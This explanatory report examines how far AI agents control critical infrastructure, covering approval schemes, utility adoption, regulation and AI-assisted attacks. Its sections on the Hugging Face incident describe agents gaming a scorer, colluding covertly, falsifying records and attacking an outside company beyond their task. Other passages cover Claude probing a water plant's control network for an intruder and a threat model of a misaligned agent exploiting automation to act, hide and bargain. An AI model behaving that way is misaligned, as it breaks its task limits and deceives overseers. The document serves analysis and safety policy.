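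They propose instead to require approval only at selected points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Singapore's own framework for AI agents, which the companion report cites, calls for approval of high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and any others the user chooses. At a waterworks, an agent might adjust pump speeds within a narrow range by itself but need approval to change the chlorine dose or bypass a safety function. People would watch the routine actions or review them in batches, and other AI systems could help them check.

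This plan makes better use of limited attention, but each part has a weakness. A person who reviews a batch may look only at the total, like the employee who releases a payroll file. AI-assisted checking shifts some trust to a second AI system, and the Singapore Consensus warns that people may struggle to verify oversight that AI carries out. Someone also has to decide beforehand which actions are risky, and may miss some. In July 2024, for example, few people would have listed the way Virginia's data centres count voltage dips.

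The companion report also proposes graduated autonomy, in which an agent that has proved reliable needs fewer approvals. Anthropic's data on its own agents suggest that users already do something similar. Experienced users use automatic approval more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often, so they appear to move from approving each step to watching for trouble. This change from human in the loop to human on the loop works only if the agent acts slowly enough for a person to interrupt it.

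A good record is reasonable evidence of reliability if an agent makes only honest mistakes, but much weaker evidence if the agent could be misaligned and behaving well because people are checking. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes such behaviour harder to rule out. The Singapore companion report acknowledges that its controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and not the wider risk from agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue misaligned goals.

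## How far have AI agents already been given control?

Companies have let AI agents read a great deal about critical infrastructure but, as far as public records show, control very little of it. Most of the documented tools search reports or forecasts and prepare something for a person to act on. The AI systems known to move valves by themselves are learned controllers that can each do only one task, like the one at Yokkaichi. However, the records are limited, and many come from companies that sell or use the software.

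### Four degrees of access

| Access | What the AI does | What a person still does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searches and summarises data | Decides what to do, and does it | California's outage assistant |
| Advising | Recommends a specific action | Judges the recommendation and carries it out | eGridGPT, a laboratory prototype |
| Changing things after approval | Prepares an action and carries it out once approved | Signs off on each action | Shopping agents that wait for the user to confirm |
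| Acting alone | Carries out actions within limits | Sets the limits, and may watch | The distillation column at Yokkaichi |

The biggest technical step is from an agent that only gives advice to one that makes changes after approval. An agent that only advises needs no password that can alter equipment, so a bad recommendation has no effect until an operator acts on it. An agent that makes changes after approval already has such a password, and only software makes it wait. If that software fails, or somebody switches off the approval step to save time, the agent can act alone without any new access.

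An AI assistant that only reads data can also cause harm. If it leaves one outage out of a summary of 200, the engineer who relies on the summary may never learn of it. The engineer still makes every decision, but with information missing, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003.

### Assistants for grid operators

In July 2025, California's grid operator, CAISO, announced a trial of Genie, an assistant developed by the software company OATI. CAISO's engineers had been scanning reports of planned outages for keywords, sometimes 200 or 300 reports at a time, and several departments searched the same reports for different words. Genie searches the reports and drafts a report of its findings. Engineers still work out how each outage would affect the grid. CAISO has left open the possibility of automating more if the tool proves reliable. Most public information about Genie comes from CAISO and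 OATI, and neither has published an error rate.

PJM and ERCOT have applied AI mainly to interconnection, the process of deciding whether a new power plant or large customer can connect to the grid and what upgrades it would need. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM and the utility Duke Energy use AI to speed up parts of this process. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for the same purpose. Interconnection studies take months or years and don't operate any equipment. A mistake could still lead PJM to approve a connection that its lines can't support, but engineers would have a long time to find it.

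Some planned tools are closer to the control room. Under a programme called the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy is funding AI that would help manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). The funding shows what officials want, but operators may not rely on the tools for years.

The best-known design for a control-room adviser is eGridGPT, a prototype from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies). An operator describes a problem, and a language model reads the relevant procedures and grid data and proposes a response. The system then tests the response in a digital twin, a simulation of the actual grid, and shows the result to the operator, who decides whether to use the response.

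Language models can give a fluent explanation for an action that would overload a line. Testing the action in simulation can catch such errors because the simulation calculates the power flows separately, giving the operator a second source of information. But a simulation can reveal only the problems it models. A digital twin built before July 2024 would probably have modelled Virginia's data centres as ordinary customers and failed to predict their sudden disconnection that month. No grid operator appears to use eGridGPT in a live control room.

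### What utilities use

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their AI policies, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year. The commission's definition of AI covers both systems that make predictions and those that make decisions, so the lists should include long-established forecasting models as well as new agents.

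The order opened an inquiry, so its examples are ones regulators already knew about. Utilities use AI to predict outages and electricity use. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to find spare capacity for large customers, and the New York Power Authority analyses drone images to see where trees need cutting. Con Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and spotting equipment problems early. In all of these examples, AI reads data or gives advice. Regulators could learn more from the lists, but only if utilities state what each system can change and who approves the change.

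Many utilities may not know how much control they have given AI agents. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Without a record of this, a utility can count outages and complaints, but it can't tell whether the AI was right or an operator corrected it.

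How a utility gets its AI also affects how much it knows about that AI. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025), describes three routes: building a system, buying a product that already contains one, or installing devices such as smart meters with AI inside. Large utilities can test several tools and negotiate changes, while small ones usually buy what a supplier offers and have little power to change the design. Some small utilities are also less closely regulated, which lets them adopt new technology faster. A small utility could therefore acquire an agent through an ordinary software update without anyone there deciding to adopt one.

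One of the report's examples came from within the industry. Dairyland Power Cooperative launched VoltWrite, a private generative AI system that it also offers to other rural cooperatives. Field inspectors can use it through augmented-reality glasses. Dairyland, which sells the system, says VoltWrite avoids the security risks of public AI models.

### Claims from suppliers

Almost all the public evidence about agents that change industrial equipment comes from suppliers. In May 2025 Siemens announced AI agents for industrial automation that would carry out whole processes by themselves, and forecast productivity gains of up to 50%. It didn't say in the announcement how many plants have an agent changing a live process, or how often an engineer approves the agent's work. "Autonomous" in such announcements may mean that the software writes a controller program without step-by-step instructions,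 and an engineer then reviews and loads the program. It may also mean that the software adjusts a running machine. Buyers would need to ask which one they are getting, because the two give the software very different amounts of control.

Learned controllers that are not language models, such as the one at Yokkaichi, are better documented. No comparable public account describes a language-model agent operating breakers, pumps or valves without human approval. Companies might have reasons to keep such a project quiet, so the lack of a public account is only moderate evidence that no such project exists.

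*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as "increasingly proposed" for fields such as power systems and communication networks. The survey found the same gaps in all four fields it examined, including inadequate human oversight and a lack of standard tests for whether an agent can be trusted. It also found differences between what benchmarks measure and what real operations require. An agent may complete every task in a grid simulator and still have no reliable way to recognise when conditions differ from those it was tested in.

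### Office agents with access to the plant

An AI agent outside a control room can still affect it. In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and other agencies published AI guidance that places most language models at Purdue levels 4 and 5, the business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. If data can only leave the plant, an agent on these networks can read it but can't change anything in the plant. The guidance's examples at these levels also include autonomous defence of both office IT and operational technology (OT). Such software may need authority to disconnect a suspicious computer from the network, and that could be a computer operators are using.

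Nobody seems to have published a count of office agents whose credentials give them access to operational technology (OT). An agent could get such access without anyone deciding to automate the plant. Suppose a utility wants an agent to schedule pump repairs. The agent needs readings from the SCADA archive, and the quickest way to provide them is to let it use an engineer's existing account. That account can also change setpoints, so the agent could change them on its own, even though the utility approved it only for scheduling.

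A second set of guidance, issued in 2026 by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, covers agents specifically and describes a similar hypothetical case. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. The company checks these permissions once, at the start. An intruder later gets into a minor tool the agent uses and can then use it to alter contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent took each action.

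Another example involves no outside intruder. An agent that installs updates has permission to change files on every device. An employee asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall's logs, which record who has connected to what. The agent does both without asking why, as a human technician might have, even though the employee has no authority to delete the logs.

### Anthropic's measurements

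Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some of the few large-scale figures on how much human approval agents' actions receive in practice. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) made by agents that its customers had built on its Claude models. To protect privacy, its researchers had Claude classify each call and did not read the customers' data themselves.

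| Claude's classification | Share of tool calls | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval | 80% | 799,000 |
| A person involved in some way | 73% | 729,000 |
| Irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% | 8,000 |

Anthropic describes 73% of the calls as having a human in the loop "in some way", which is a much looser standard than a person approving the action before it takes effect. Claude was nearly always correct when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none, for example when the agent was processing a message a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats the figure as an upper bound. The figure could also be too low, since a customer may review an agent's work later in a process that Anthropic can't see.

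People were less involved in more complex tasks. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also bring them harder tasks.

Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, support the second explanation. Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the setting. New users let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops) to about 9%. The work was mostly programming, where mistakes are fairly easy to test for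 and reverse.

The study provides little evidence about infrastructure. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic also left out any group of similar actions that came from too few customers, so a handful of utilities with agents in their control rooms wouldn't have appeared. Some of the riskiest groups looked like security tests, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether its customers' agents were making real or simulated financial trades. The data end in early 2026, and developers have released far more capable agents since.

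The low share of irreversible actions may be an underestimate, because a system that classifies commands might count one as reversible even when its effects are not. An agent at a waterworks could restore an old setpoint as exactly as software restores an old version of a file, but it could not recover water that had already overflowed.

Anthropic concludes that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It recommends ensuring that people can monitor agents and step in. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from such a policy, but its argument fits the independent evidence on approval fatigue. The argument applies best to work like programming, where a person has time to notice a problem and undo it.

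### What security agencies advise

CISA and ASD's ACSC want a person in the loop where AI actively controls operational technology (OT). They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions, because a model can produce a plausible but false reading or explanation. Their guidance uses "safety" to mean protection from physical harm, so the warning covers a decision to keep a boiler running at high pressure, but perhaps not a decision about which pump to run for the lowest electricity bill. These decisions can be hard to separate in a real plant, because the pump that is cheapest to run may also be about to fail.

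The agencies also ask owners to consider whether an established tool would work before trying AI. They say operators who use AI should know how to check it by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or listening to the machine. They warn that false alarms from AI could distract operators and that staff may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. The fallback to the ordinary controls at Yokkaichi depends on staff keeping those skills.

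In stricter 2026 guidance on agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. They suggest first asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all. One of their reasons for caution is misalignment. In their example, an agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might switch off security updates because they require a restart.

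The same agencies say that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and support "mission-critical capabilities". If so, some owners are already not following the advice. Neither document is binding, and the agencies do not publish figures on how many companies follow them. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the American electricity sector in 2025 and expected standards to lag behind adoption. They suggest basing the level of supervision on the consequences. An AI that writes customers' energy reports can run with little supervision, while one that operates protective equipment may need conventional controls to fall back on and conditions under which people take over.

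### The EU AI Act

In its entry for critical infrastructure, Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists safety components of utilities, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure as high-risk uses of AI. According to the Act's introductory text, these components protect people, property or the infrastructure itself. Examples include a system that monitors water pressure and one that controls fire alarms in a data centre. Software used only for cybersecurity does not count as a safety component.

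This leaves out a lot of AI in infrastructure. A model that chooses the cheapest mix of power plants has an economic purpose, so its supplier could argue that it isn't a safety component. A regulator might reply that its failure could endanger people. The Act also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare material for a human assessment. An assistant like CAISO's might well qualify if a European operator used it.

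Article 14 sets out the oversight that a high-risk system must allow. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

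None of these measures requires a person to approve an action before it takes effect. They have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, so an operator on the loop could satisfy Article 14 if the system acts slowly enough for an override to be useful. The drafters could have required sign-off for waterworks and power grids, as they did in the same article for AI systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. For those systems, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

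Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This could help in a case like Piper Alpha, where people on connected platforms believed they couldn't stop production.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were late. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Until then, European operators do not have to meet Article 14, and much depends on older rules for product safety, cybersecurity and each sector.

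### State laws in the United States

Montana passed one of the first American laws on AI-controlled infrastructure in April 2025. Its Right to Compute Act mainly restricts the government's power to limit people's use of computers and AI. If an AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, the Act also requires the organisation that deployed the system to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework such as NIST's.

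The bill's short title refers to shutdowns of AI-controlled infrastructure, and an early version would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control. The enacted law requires only the policy, which the operator may write after deployment. A careful operator would probably include a way to switch the AI off, but the law doesn't require that or human approval of the AI's actions.

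A California bill from the same year, SB 833, would have required state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure to have a person monitor AI systems in real time and approve their actions beforehand. It did not become law that year. New York's order is less demanding but may be more useful at this stage, because legislators who don't know what AI already controls can't easily tell which actions need approval.

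### Is adoption outrunning safeguards?

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they still have. They expect AI to replace some workers, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene in time or reverse a decision. They want owners and governments to act now because safeguards would also become more expensive to add once companies depend on the technology.

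Pendleton and colleagues describe AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid. That is accurate for forecasting, since programs like PJM's dispatch need estimates of demand and wind, and learned models increasingly supply them. It doesn't describe agents well, because in the documented cases they mostly read and advise. The comparison with the internet is more persuasive. Utilities connected their equipment for convenience and inadvertently gave intruders a way in. An office agent with an engineer's password could create the same problem.

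Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, agrees that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring the networks where it runs. Lee heads Dragos, which sells such monitoring, and so has a commercial interest in the warning. Wilden's reporting gives the warning some support, because utilities that can't reconstruct what an AI system did would struggle to detect a bad action.

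Operators have good reasons to want more help from AI, and waiting has drawbacks. Stewart and colleagues point out that demand from data centres follows their computing work rather than the weather or the time of day, which makes it hard to predict with the usual methods. They expect a modern grid to involve more choices than people can process. ENEOS has turned to AI partly because it is short of experienced operators. If AI shortens interconnection studies, new power plants can start sooner, and a grid with more spare capacity is less likely to need emergency cuts. But the Idaho researchers also warn that relying on AI could leave people unable to understand the grid that powers it.

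These reasons make a stronger case for letting agents read and advise than for letting them act alone. Relays and governors already handle the actions that can't wait for a person, and a language model would be too slow to replace them. Decisions that take hours, such as planning an outage or starting a coal plant, leave time for a person to sign off. An agent acting alone would save the most effort on jobs that fall between these two speeds, such as reviewing PJM's dispatch, but a mistake in that work can spread across a region before the next dispatch solution is due.

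## Could an AI agent gain access by itself?

An AI agent would have to break in if no operator had given it access. In January 2026, an intruder used AI models from two companies to get as far as the edge of the control systems at the water utility serving Mexico's Monterrey metropolitan area. The intruder, whom nobody has publicly identified, attacked the utility during a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations.

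### The Monterrey intrusion

Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's files in late February. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* uses more than 350 of them, mostly AI-written programs, to reconstruct who did what. The intruder directed the campaign, and Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work. It planned steps, wrote programs and rewrote them when they failed. OpenAI's GPT models analysed the collected data and wrote up the results in Spanish.

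Once inside the utility's office network, the intruder told Claude to gather information about it. The intruder had shown no interest in control systems and no real knowledge of them. Claude found a server that links the office to the plant, worked out what it was for, rated it an important target and looked for a way through it. Its attempts failed, and Dragos found no further sign that the intruder had breached the control systems.

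Claude therefore picked out the plant by itself, but a person had started the intrusion and wanted it to succeed. This was misuse rather than misalignment, so it is evidence of a model's capabilities but not of what it would do unasked. Because a model can pick out such a target by itself, someone who breaks into an office network to steal data may end up trying to enter a plant without having planned to. Dragos reports that it took hours to get from entering the office network to identifying its link with the plant, and that people working by hand usually take considerably longer. This leaves staff less time to notice the office breach before an attempt on the plant's network.

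Dragos concludes that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough without the kind of monitoring it sells. Its more reassuring findings deserve extra weight because they don't help it sell that monitoring. The models used well-known methods and contributed nothing new against industrial equipment, and Dragos has not seen AI autonomously disrupt infrastructure anywhere. But this kind of evidence would not include a successful intrusion that left no files behind.

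### Planning an attack

Frenos tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems. CyberScoop describes the company as specialising in penetration testing of operational technology, which means breaking into customers' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 in which models were asked for a complete attack plan.

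| Models | Attempts that produced a complete plan |
|---|---|
| The three most successful | About 90% |
| Best non-American open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files needed to run it, so anyone can use or modify a copy. Frenos did not name any of the ten models, so outsiders can't check the results or work out why they vary so much. The models that did worse may have lacked the skill or refused to help.

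Frenos gave the models information about the possible targets and asked them to put the steps together. A sensible plan can still fail if that information is out of date. A real intruder has to discover the layout, find out which parts of their information are wrong, recover from failed steps and avoid attracting attention throughout. The 90% figure doesn't measure any of these abilities, but it does show that for some models, knowing what to do with good information is no longer much of an obstacle.

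Frenos has a commercial reason to publish alarming results. Its tests could also understate what the models can do, because the researchers used a fairly simple setup to guide them. Co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better one would have raised the scores. Sabin adds that a failed attack can still do damage, since some industrial equipment reacts badly to unexpected commands. An agent with a poor plan could disrupt a plant without achieving its goal.

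### Simulated industrial networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has them both plan and carry out attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice. One, "The Last Ones", represents a company's office network and takes 32 steps to complete. Another, "Cooling Tower", represents an attack on an industrial control system and takes seven.

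For a while no model could finish the industrial range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model got stuck on the office computers that came before the control system, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos had. Neither model reached the control system, so their failures didn't show that it was hard to attack.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed all seven steps in three of ten attempts, in results from May 2026. It finished the office range in six of ten. With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

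Small gains in reliability matter a great deal in an attack with several steps. If the seven steps were equally hard and independent of one another, a model that completed 30% of its attempts would be getting each step right about 84% of the time:

0.84⁷ ≈ 0.30

With a 95% chance of success at each step, the same model would finish about 70% of its attempts. Real steps are not equally hard, as the earlier failures on the office computers show, but the calculation helps explain how a range can go from unsolved to regularly solved within months.

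The simulation differs from a defended live site in several ways. AISI's ranges test what a model does once it has initial access to a network, not whether it can get in from outside. A range must also contain a route to the target to be solvable, but a plant with well-separated networks may not have one. At a live site, security staff may spot the intruder, and operators may notice a pump behaving oddly and take over by hand. The Decoder called it an open question whether GPT-5.5 or Mythos could succeed against well-defended systems, and the May results don't settle that.

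They are also half a year old, and the field moves quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of that trend. These tasks test separate skills rather than whole attacks, so the estimate doesn't directly give a success rate for attacks on an industrial network.

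Developers can monitor the models they host and cut off people who misuse them, but they can't do this for an open-weight model running on someone else's computers. AISI found open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. On the longer ranges, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. If the gap is still seven months, an open-weight model could match the May result on the industrial range around the end of 2026. It might take longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance.

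### The break-in at Hugging Face

The intruder in Monterrey wanted Claude to break in. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, without being asked. The incident didn't involve the controls of a power grid, water utility, industrial plant or any other infrastructure.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code to prove it succeeded.

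OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Unintended faults in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and these agents looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the codes without doing the tasks. But after reading a paper about the test, the agents treated it as likely that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without going any further.

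Instead they looked for information about how the scorer worked, and the search led them to Hugging Face. About 700 agents joined the attack and ran their own programs on the company's servers. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time soon took part anyway. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

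They also organised themselves. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and others ran experiments that could ruin their own scores but would produce information for the group. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of the results. At least 96 of about 1,300 agents had false entries in their records, which they had created while testing ways to mislead the scorer. The investigators found only small falsifications that were easy to spot, though they could have missed better-hidden ones.

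This is good evidence that agents can ignore the boundaries of a task and attack an outside company to get a higher score, but weaker evidence about what an agent that schedules pump repairs would do. Hacking was already the agents' assigned task in ExploitGym, and the additional step was choosing a different target. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model known for its persistence. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

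The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, though according to the report, nothing removed was important to the conclusions except where noted. The scope excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, both of which matter for infrastructure.

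There is some evidence on the first question. OpenAI has disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they kept breaking into the company's own systems after 13 July. AISI reported unsanctioned behaviour in one of its own exercises, which involved 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a supplier or software that the target trusts. Such attacks may still be rare, but the agents' conduct at Hugging Face no longer looks like an isolated case.

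### The 2026 attacks on American water systems

People with political motives have been attacking real infrastructure, including some of the smallest utilities. On 7 April 2026, the US environmental regulator, the FBI and two other agencies warned that attackers linked to Iran were exploiting control equipment at drinking water and wastewater systems and had disrupted some of it (EPA, 2026). A CISA bulletin also lists energy companies and local governments as targets.

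In a larger wave in July, attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in at least 12 states, according to CISA figures reported in SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). State officials put the number in Minnesota at over 30, according to McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). The July targets were a tiny share of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States.

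The harm was limited. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities told customers to boil their water, took their systems offline and switched to manual operation. The attackers affected water pressure in some towns. CISA did not describe any of the attacks as causing significant disruption.

On 19 August, US agencies warned of an "active threat" from attackers using AI-generated programs against a type of programmable logic controller common in infrastructure, according to The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, said on LinkedIn that it was the first such alert he had seen about operational technology, CyberScoop reported.

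*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) pointed out that the same type of controller had played a key role in the attacks on water systems. This shared controller type is the only public link between the AI-generated programs and the July wave. The agencies did not identify the attackers they were warning about, and described their activity as reconnaissance and developing capabilities. They issued the warning weeks after the wave began. AI may have helped with the July attacks, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it did, and nothing suggests that an AI agent chose the targets or ran the attacks by itself.

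Experts who spoke to Sabin thought AI was mainly saving attackers time and study. Markus Mueller, of the security company Nozomi Networks, said attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or work through its technical manuals before attacking it. This matters most for small utilities, because attackers who had little reason to spend weeks of expert work on a town of 2,000 people may be willing to use a model for an hour.

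### How much does separation still protect?

The usual defence is to separate the office network from the control network. At Monterrey, Claude found this barrier, understood what lay behind it and tried to get through, but failed. A connection that can physically carry data only out of the plant is a stronger defence, however capable the agent on the office network is.

Many plants have little separation to protect them. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports that Dragos' annual review describes many industrial sites where intruders can get from the office to the plant with limited resistance. Intruders can also get in through suppliers. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, warns that engineering firms and equipment vendors often have trusted access to many plants at once, so one compromised supplier can expose dozens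 of owners. An agent whose owner has given it an engineer's password doesn't need to break through the separation.

Cheap attempts also make weak spots easier to find. Suppose that an attempt has only a 1% chance of getting into any one plant. Across 100 similar plants, with independent chances, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A human team might not have had time to try all 100. Security therefore depends more than it used to on the worst-protected plants and less on the average quality of separation. A program can also search around the clock, which makes it more likely to find a forgotten connection that would once have gone unnoticed for years. Dragos is right that plants need monitoring as well as barriers, because monitoring gives staff a chance to respond when an attempt gets through.

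The water systems that attackers reached over the internet in July had no separation between the equipment and the internet, so an intruder didn't need to cross an office network first. The remedies in the August warning were conventional, as Garcia noted, and CISA has published guidance to help utilities reduce their exposure to the internet. The federal government has had trouble requiring even basic measures. The EPA tried under President Biden but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

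Removing a controller from the open internet protects it from remote attackers whether or not they use AI. But a small waterworks may have connected it so that the one operator on call could check the pumps from home at night. Without that connection, the waterworks has to pay for a more secure one, or the operator has to drive to the site.

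## What would this automation give a misaligned AI agent?

The main reason to think existing automation could help a misaligned AI agent is that, where software has replaced employees, there may be nobody left who could refuse to help it. In 1950, anyone who wanted to misuse a power grid or a bank needed many employees to go along with it, and any of them could refuse or call the police. An agent with an engineer's access to an automated plant could open a valve by sending a command to the controller, without having to persuade an operator.

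### The argument in steps

1. Some infrastructure functions carry out any valid command without a person's sign-off.
2. They check whether a command is valid, but not what the sender wants to achieve.
3. An AI agent could become able to send valid commands.
4. The agent could then make those functions act without any person's consent.
5. With enough of these functions, it could do great harm or gain power that people would struggle to take back.

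The amount of automation overstates how much infrastructure a misaligned AI agent could control just by sending commands. Payment software, brokers' order systems and virtual power plants act on commands. Relays and governors act on measurements, so an agent would have to change their settings or falsify the measurements. PJM's five-minute dispatch still needs a dispatcher's approval, so the agent would have to deceive the dispatcher.

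Validity checks test much more than a password. At Citigroup in 2022, hard blocks stopped $248 billion of a $444 billion order from a trader who was authorized to trade. A misaligned agent would likewise be limited to actions that such checks let through. But people design the checks around the mistakes they expect, and the New York Fed's software had no rule for a theft like the one from Bangladesh Bank.

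Step 3 describes the present least accurately, because the documented agents mostly read and advise, and Claude failed to get into the plant at Monterrey. It could also change the fastest, since a utility only has to let a scheduling agent use an engineer's account.

If the first three steps hold, so does step 4, but only for the moment of the action. People who approved a rule in advance can withdraw it once they see what is happening. The agent can therefore act without their consent, but it still relies on them not noticing in time.

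Step 5 needs much more than automation. It depends on how many functions one agent can reach, what limits each function has, and how long the agent can keep its access.

### Four possible gains

An agent's direct effect would depend mostly on the equipment it controlled. If an agent switched off all the home batteries in the California test, the loss would be like the failure of a medium-sized gas plant, which large grids are built to survive. To cause a blackout, an agent would probably need to control several large resources at once, or act when the grid was already in trouble, as Spain's was in April 2025. A small waterworks has less backup, so one bad setpoint could affect its customers more than losing those batteries would affect electricity customers in California.

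The agent would also gain speed. A language model may take several seconds to choose an action, which is slow for a control system, but the agent could use faster machines to carry out its choices. It could enter one new target, and a controller would then adjust the equipment toward that target thousands of times without further instructions.

Automation could also help an agent hide. In many plants, software changes setpoints all the time, so one more change by a trusted account may not look odd. At Yokkaichi, operators watching a well-behaved AI couldn't tell whether its unfamiliar valve movements were mistakes. But automatic systems behave regularly and keep detailed records, which makes some unusual actions easier to spot than they would be among people. Concealment also tends to end when the effect is large enough for customers to notice, so it is most useful for preparing an action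 or for harm that builds up slowly, such as small thefts or neglected maintenance.

The last possible gain is resources or bargaining power. An agent could use money to buy computing power and control of a service to back a threat. Criminals have already gained a strong bargaining position without operating the service they disrupted. In May 2021, ransomware hit the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution and paid about $4.4 million, roughly half of which US authorities later recovered.

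An AI agent would find it harder to collect a ransom than a human extortionist would. It would need somewhere to keep the money and someone willing to sell it computing power. A threat also reveals that the agent has access, which prompts people to look for it and cut it off. Bargaining would work best for an agent whose access people couldn't quickly remove.

### What happens during a two-minute review?

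A PJM dispatcher takes about two minutes to review one set of instructions. In that time, an automatic signal sent every two seconds goes out 60 times.

| System | Rate | In two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PLC with a 50-millisecond cycle | 20 cycles a second | 2,400 cycles |
| PJM's regulation signal | One every two seconds | 60 signals |
| Visa | About 8,000 payments a second | About 950,000 payments |
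| FedNow | 5 million payments a quarter | About 76 payments |
| Fedwire | 210 million payments a year, over about 22 hours each working day | About 1,270 payments, worth nearly $7 billion |
| Knight Capital's faulty software | More than 4 million trades in 45 minutes | About 178,000 trades |

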